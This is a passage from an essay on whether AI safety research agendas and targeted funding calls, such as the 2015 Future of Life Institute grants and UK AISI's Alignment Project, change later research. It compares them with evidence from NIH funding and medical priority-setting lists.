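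Measuring how much each item outgrew its matches would use more of the information than recording only whether it did, but one topic that grew unusually fast could then decide the result. Combining several agendas would add items, but agendas often repeat one another. Scalable oversight, for example, is in both the 2016 list and DeepMind's 2025 plan, and counting it twice would not provide two independent tests.

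## How a descriptive list can still change later work

An agenda that lists only projects already under way can't have started them, but it could still affect the next ones. A funder might copy its headings into a call for proposals, a student might pick a thesis topic from it, and people who had been working on the same problem under different names might find each other. Testing whether an agenda had any of these effects takes evidence about who received money, who joined the field and what they did differently afterwards.

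### Grants for the 2015 priorities

One early list came with funding. In January 2015, attendees at a Future of Life Institute conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI contributed suggestions to a document on research priorities. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) give many examples of useful research and warn that the list is not exhaustive. More than 8,000 people signed an open letter based on the document.

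After the conference, Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million, and the institute published the priorities alongside a call for proposals. In July, Tegmark (2015) announced in *And the winners are…* that 37 teams, chosen from almost 300 proposals, would share about $7 million over three years. The grants included $1.5 million for a research centre run by Oxford and Cambridge and $136,000 for a study of how to keep AI weapons under human control, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*. Other teams planned to work on AI systems that learn what people prefer, on systems that explain their decisions, and on the economic effects of AI.

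The priorities were broad enough to cover all of this and much that came later. The 2020 agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* notes that many of its own directions "may be viewed as approaches to the broader priorities" of the 2015 document. Because the list was so broad, later work that fits it is weak evidence of its influence, and what the recipients did with the money matters more.

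Some grant recipients mostly continued their existing work. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, reported that her existing research project, AI Impacts, would use its $49,310 for another year of work, which was enough for a part-time researcher. Benja Fallenstein, who had co-written MIRI's 2014 agenda, received a grant to study the subject of that agenda, how to keep superintelligent systems aligned with human values. Russell, first author on the priorities document, also led one of the funded projects. Even so, if AI Impacts would have stopped without the money, its grant caused a year of research without changing anyone's direction.

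Open Philanthropy was better placed than most funders to judge what would have happened without its grant, because it joined the competition late. It had seen the applications and thought that good ones would go unfunded, so it added $1,186,000. In *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), its staff wrote that the extra projects were very unlikely to have won money from the competition otherwise, since Musk's contribution to this round was capped at $6 million. They also thought it fairly likely that some of the successful projects would have found money elsewhere, but doubted that most would have. The rejected applicants could help test that guess, because some of them presumably did the work anyway. Open Philanthropy could not publish their proposals, so anyone checking would need the Future of Life Institute's help.

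The terms of the competition may have influenced the research as much as the list did. The organisers told finalists that they were more likely to succeed if they asked for less than $100,000. Open Philanthropy spoke to several applicants who were considering withdrawing because the proposals were long and the grants modest. It thought this might partly explain why some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds, and why deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the winners. With a different budget, the same list might have led to more research on deep learning, which soon dominated the field.

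Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, helped review the competition's first-round applications about a year before he and his co-authors published their own agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The directions that Open Philanthropy found promising included robustness to changes of context and systems that accurately estimate their own uncertainty, both of which fall under distributional shift in the later agenda. Amodei already knew these problems from speech recognition, so the applications may have added little. Still, 300 proposals are an unusually good record of what people want to work on, and reading them would help anyone write the next list.

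### How much money it takes to change direction

The best measurements of whether targeted funding changes what researchers study come from medicine. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds many projects that scientists propose themselves, but it also issues calls for research on narrow topics such as brain tumours in children. In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, Myers (2019) describes a study of calls that each offered roughly $2–3 million. He obtained records of who applied and what they published before and after.

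Myers compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Comparing all winners with all losers would have been misleading, because better scientists win more often. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call. Targeted money therefore changed what people worked on, but both differences faded after four to five years.

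Myers also estimated how much money it takes to get a scientist to change topic. For each call, he looked at how much money was available, how closely the topic resembled a scientist's earlier work, and whether that scientist applied. If scientists apply for distant topics only when the sums are large, their choices show how much money makes up for the trouble of changing. He estimated that a scientist would need the prospect of roughly $4 million to change the content of their work by 30%, which is much more than any common type of NIH grant provides.

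Similarity to their earlier work mattered far more than money in scientists' decisions to apply. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the boost to a scientist's chance of applying was about 100 times as large for the best-matched 1% as for someone at the 80th percentile of similarity. Funded research therefore matches the call mostly because of who applies. In this respect, a funding call resembles an agenda that describes existing work, except that it also gives the people doing that work more money.

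*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020) also suggests that scientists who pursue targeted calls are more productive, which may more than offset the extra cost of moving them to new topics.

AI safety grants look small beside the $4 million estimate. If the Oxford and Cambridge centre received $1.5 million of the 2015 money, the other 36 teams averaged only about $150,000 each. The comparison is rough, though, because a biologist who changes topic may need new equipment and staff, while a machine learning researcher can often reuse the same code and computers. The 2015 grants did not have to make researchers change topic much, since paying people already in related areas to do more would also have increased the amount of safety research.

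### The Alignment Project

In July 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project, which combined a detailed list with a much larger fund of more than £15 million from governments, companies and charities. For comparison, Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of this kind of work, gave about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

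In its call for proposals, UK AISI tried to direct research, writing that it had deliberately focused on areas the AI safety community underrates. But it also said that some areas had more detail than others largely because its own teams and collaborators had worked on them. Many of the alignment questions therefore concerned scalable oversight and debate. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, was the first author of *AI safety via debate*, and his career probably helped a good deal in getting that 2018 proposal onto a funder's list.

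The call also invited projects on problems it did not list and encouraged anyone who saw "connections between your research and these challenges" to apply. This is a sensible way to bring in outsiders, but it also gives people a reason to present existing work in the funder's terms.

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60. New partners raised the fund to £27 million. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that OpenAI's share was £5.6 million and that the first grants went to projects in eight countries.

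Two of the projects that UK AISI describes suggest how far the recipients moved from their earlier work. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying mechanism design, the economics of rules and incentives, to the control of AI systems. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a method of training neural networks that Silverstein helped develop. The method's results follow a known probability distribution, and the researchers want to know whether that makes it easier to steer a model towards safer behaviour. Both teams brought their own tools to a question about AI safety. We would expect this from Myers's findings, because it is much easier for researchers to apply their expertise to a new problem than to change their expertise.

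The effect of the list is hard to separate from the effect of the money. The institute might have received many of the same applications if it had offered £27 million for "anything that makes AI safer". It could use its records to help separate the two effects by counting how many proposals addressed a listed problem and how many brought their own, then ask the applicants when they first thought of their projects. It could also check whether the areas described in more detail attracted more applications. Since the institute says the extra detail doesn't reflect importance, a strong pattern would suggest that the wording had an effect, although areas its teams had worked on may also have had more researchers to begin with.

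The institute planned a second round for summer 2026. But by August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said that applications were closed and a similar programme was unlikely that year, though it expected to run other academic grants. If the effects fade as they did at the NIH, the economists may return to their earlier subjects when the funding ends.

### Follow-up studies of medical lists

Some priority lists in medicine are meant to guide new research rather than describe existing work. The James Lind Alliance, a British organisation, brings patients, carers and clinicians together to choose ten research priorities for a condition. They collect questions through a survey, check that nobody has already answered them, and settle the final ten at a workshop.

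The resulting lists differ a good deal from current research. *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research* (Crowe, Fenton and colleagues, 2015) found that drugs made up 18% of the treatments in these priorities, compared with 37% in non-commercial trials and 86% in commercial ones.

Tatum, in *Translating Research Priorities into Funded Research*, examined what had become of 525 of the priorities. Of these, 17% had led to funded research, finished or under way. The figure was 45% when earlier steps towards research were included. Priorities nearer the top of a list were more likely to get funding, as were those that specified the patients, the treatment, the alternative and the outcome to measure.

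The World Health Organization's newborn-health list seemed to do far better, with at least moderate uptake for 19 of its 20 leading questions. Much of the gap may come from differences in how uptake was measured. But researchers themselves had scored the newborn-health questions, and a list may seem more successful the closer it is to existing research. Both the newborn-health figure and Tatum's 17% may include projects that would have gone ahead without a list.

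For *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?* (2020), Staley, Crowe and colleagues interviewed 20 people with experience of 25 of these partnerships to find out why some lists got further than others. Publishing the ten priorities was rarely enough, because somebody had to turn each broad topic into a research question and then find a funder whose remit it suited. Inviting funders to the meetings could start a relationship but didn't secure their support. Some clinical researchers objected to the list on Lyme disease from the start, and seven years later no British research had addressed its priorities.

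Impressions of a list's influence can differ greatly from how papers cite it. For *Uptake and Impact of priority setting exercises in nutrition research publications*, Hawwash, Pinxten and colleagues read 338 papers that cited one or more of 21 priority lists and recorded the reason for each citation. Only 28 papers, or 8.3%, acted on a question from a list, and the median was one such paper per list. Nearly two-thirds cited a list only as background.

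Yet when Hawwash and colleagues surveyed people who had written such lists, 15 of the 18 respondents with usable answers said their list had informed thinking in the field. Only two said that no funder had used it. Respondents may have overestimated their own lists' influence, and people who thought their list had failed may have been less likely to reply. But a funder can use a list without anyone citing it in a paper, so citations probably miss some influence. A fair estimate would need the funders' own records.

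Iran's national priorities, whose overall share of trials did not rise after the list came out, look more varied when broken down by disease. *Iran's research prioritization* gives these shares of all trials on communicable diseases:

| Priority | 2004–2008 (64 trials) | 2009–2013 (243 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Infections caught in hospital | 9.4% | 23.0% |
| Antimicrobial resistance | 3.1% | 13.2% |
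| Hepatitis | 14.0% | 3.7% |
| Leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease | 18.8% | 2.9% |
| All ten priorities | 62.5% | 56.4% |

The list could look like a success or a disaster, depending on whether one looked only at hospital infections or only at leishmaniasis. The early figures rest on very few trials, and the ministry published its list in 2010, a year into the period it covered. *Iran's research prioritization* also reports that researchers registered 739 trials on COVID-19 between February 2020 and August 2023. It partly credits policymakers for explaining more effectively what research they needed. The pandemic itself is a simpler explanation, since it would have produced a rush of trials under almost any list.

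### People choosing a field or a project

A descriptive list may have more effect on people who have not yet specialised, because established scientists find it hard to change subjects. A doctoral student has no laboratory to refit and no reputation in an old subject to lose. The student might use the list to choose a topic for the next five years, even if a professor would learn nothing new from it.

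A descriptive list could change later work by influencing which topics researchers choose or by bringing new researchers into the field. A student who has already decided to work on AI safety might use the Shallow Review to choose between interpretability and debate. The list changes the student's project, but the field would have gained a researcher anyway. An economist who has never thought about AI safety might find a question in the Alignment Project's call that she knows how to answer. The field then gains a researcher, though her methods may hardly change. A count of papers on one topic would not distinguish between these two effects.

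The Alignment Project seems better suited to the economist. UK AISI arranged its questions by academic discipline and advised readers to go straight to their own. Its 60 grants went to people in mathematics, economics and cognitive science, among other subjects. Some of them may already have been looking for a way into AI safety, and the size of the grants surely attracted people too. The number of countries and institutions among the applicants shows that the call reached many people, but not how many took up AI safety because of it.

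When Open Philanthropy added money to the 2015 competition, it worried that talented newcomers who were turned down might lose their enthusiasm for safety research. On this view, a call for proposals can also drive people away if it attracts hundreds of applications and rejects nearly all of them. The Alignment Project turned down more than 700 applications. Finding out what those applicants did next would be at least as informative as following the progress of the 60 who won.

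Training programmes could collect clearer evidence than funders about whether a list changes what people work on. A programme could ask applicants what they intend to work on before showing them a list of projects, then compare their answers with what they choose. If most of those who end up on a listed topic had already named it, the list changed few of their choices. The programme could also ask applicants what they would do if rejected, and contact them a year later. This would help it tell whether it had drawn people into AI safety from other fields, such as software engineering, or only changed which safety problem they studied.

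### The use of a common name

A shared name can change research even without funding. Suppose one group studies "anomaly detection" and another studies "robustness to unfamiliar inputs". Each may repeat the other's experiments because neither searches for the other's term. Once an agenda lists both under one heading, a journal editor can send one group's paper to the other for review, and a company can advertise for the skill by name.

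The field's vocabulary was still unsettled at the time of the 2015 competition, which Open Philanthropy called the first set of grants that explicitly sought to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety. As a result, some applicants complained that they couldn't tell what kinds of research were eligible, even though they had a document full of examples. A researcher with a relevant project might not have applied at all. By 2025, UK AISI could point readers to the agendas of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research for further ideas, so applicants had several descriptions of the field to compare with their own work.

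But a common heading doesn't always bring researchers together. Hawwash and colleagues found that nutrition researchers drew up priority lists without referring to older lists on similar topics. If they didn't use one another's work, a common heading can't have done much to coordinate them.

The names an agenda gives to research problems can also make old work look new. In 2015, Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University won funding for a project on making AI "robust and transparent" through anomaly detection and explanation. Statisticians had studied anomalies long before anyone wrote an AI safety agenda. The project's title fits the language of the priorities, but it doesn't reveal whether Dietterich took up a new problem, extended an old one or described the same research to a new audience. In all three cases, a count of AI safety projects would rise by one.

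To tell these apart, an investigator could compare a researcher's papers from before and after the grant. If the question, data and method stay the same and only the introduction changes, the researcher has relabelled the work. If an old method is put to a new test, as in the Stanford project, the grant may have produced something new. Simple measures of similarity between a paper and a call could miss this distinction, because anyone can borrow the call's wording. Even pure relabelling can affect later work. A paper on anomalies that appears under "AI safety" may reach a student who would never have found it under "statistics", and the student may do something its author had not thought of.

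### Crowded topics and missing ones

A list of current work may also do harm by sending people to topics that already have plenty of researchers. For example, a field might have 500 people, 10 of whom study a neglected problem. If 100 newcomers choose topics in proportion to the number of people listed under each, two join the neglected problem and its share of the field stays at 2%. If none join because they can't find a supervisor, its share falls to 1.7%. If 10 join, it rises to 3.3%. So even an accurate and complete list can keep a problem neglected, or slightly reduce its share of researchers.

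Established researchers probably add to this, since the NIH study found that they mostly apply for topics close to their own. The problem also affects funders who try to direct research. Matt Westmore, a director at a British public funder of health research, told the Irish Health Research Forum that uptake dips when his organization issues many specific calls. He said the biggest challenge was to encourage research in areas where the research community is not well placed to respond. Tobacco use ranked fourth out of ten on Iran's list of priorities for non-communicable diseases, but only 5 of 4,024 trials in five years studied it.

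A problem that nobody has studied won't appear in a catalogue of existing work, and readers may take its absence to mean that it doesn't matter. The James Lind Alliance deals with this by asking patients and clinicians what they want to know before it looks at what researchers are doing. UK AISI relied more on its own teams' knowledge, but it told readers that the uneven detail in its agenda reflected past focus and that it wanted to bring other areas up to the same level. When several groups work on the same problem, newcomers can find help and the groups can check one another's results. An agenda could keep those benefits and still help with the gaps by estimating, for each problem, how many people are working on it and how many more it could use.
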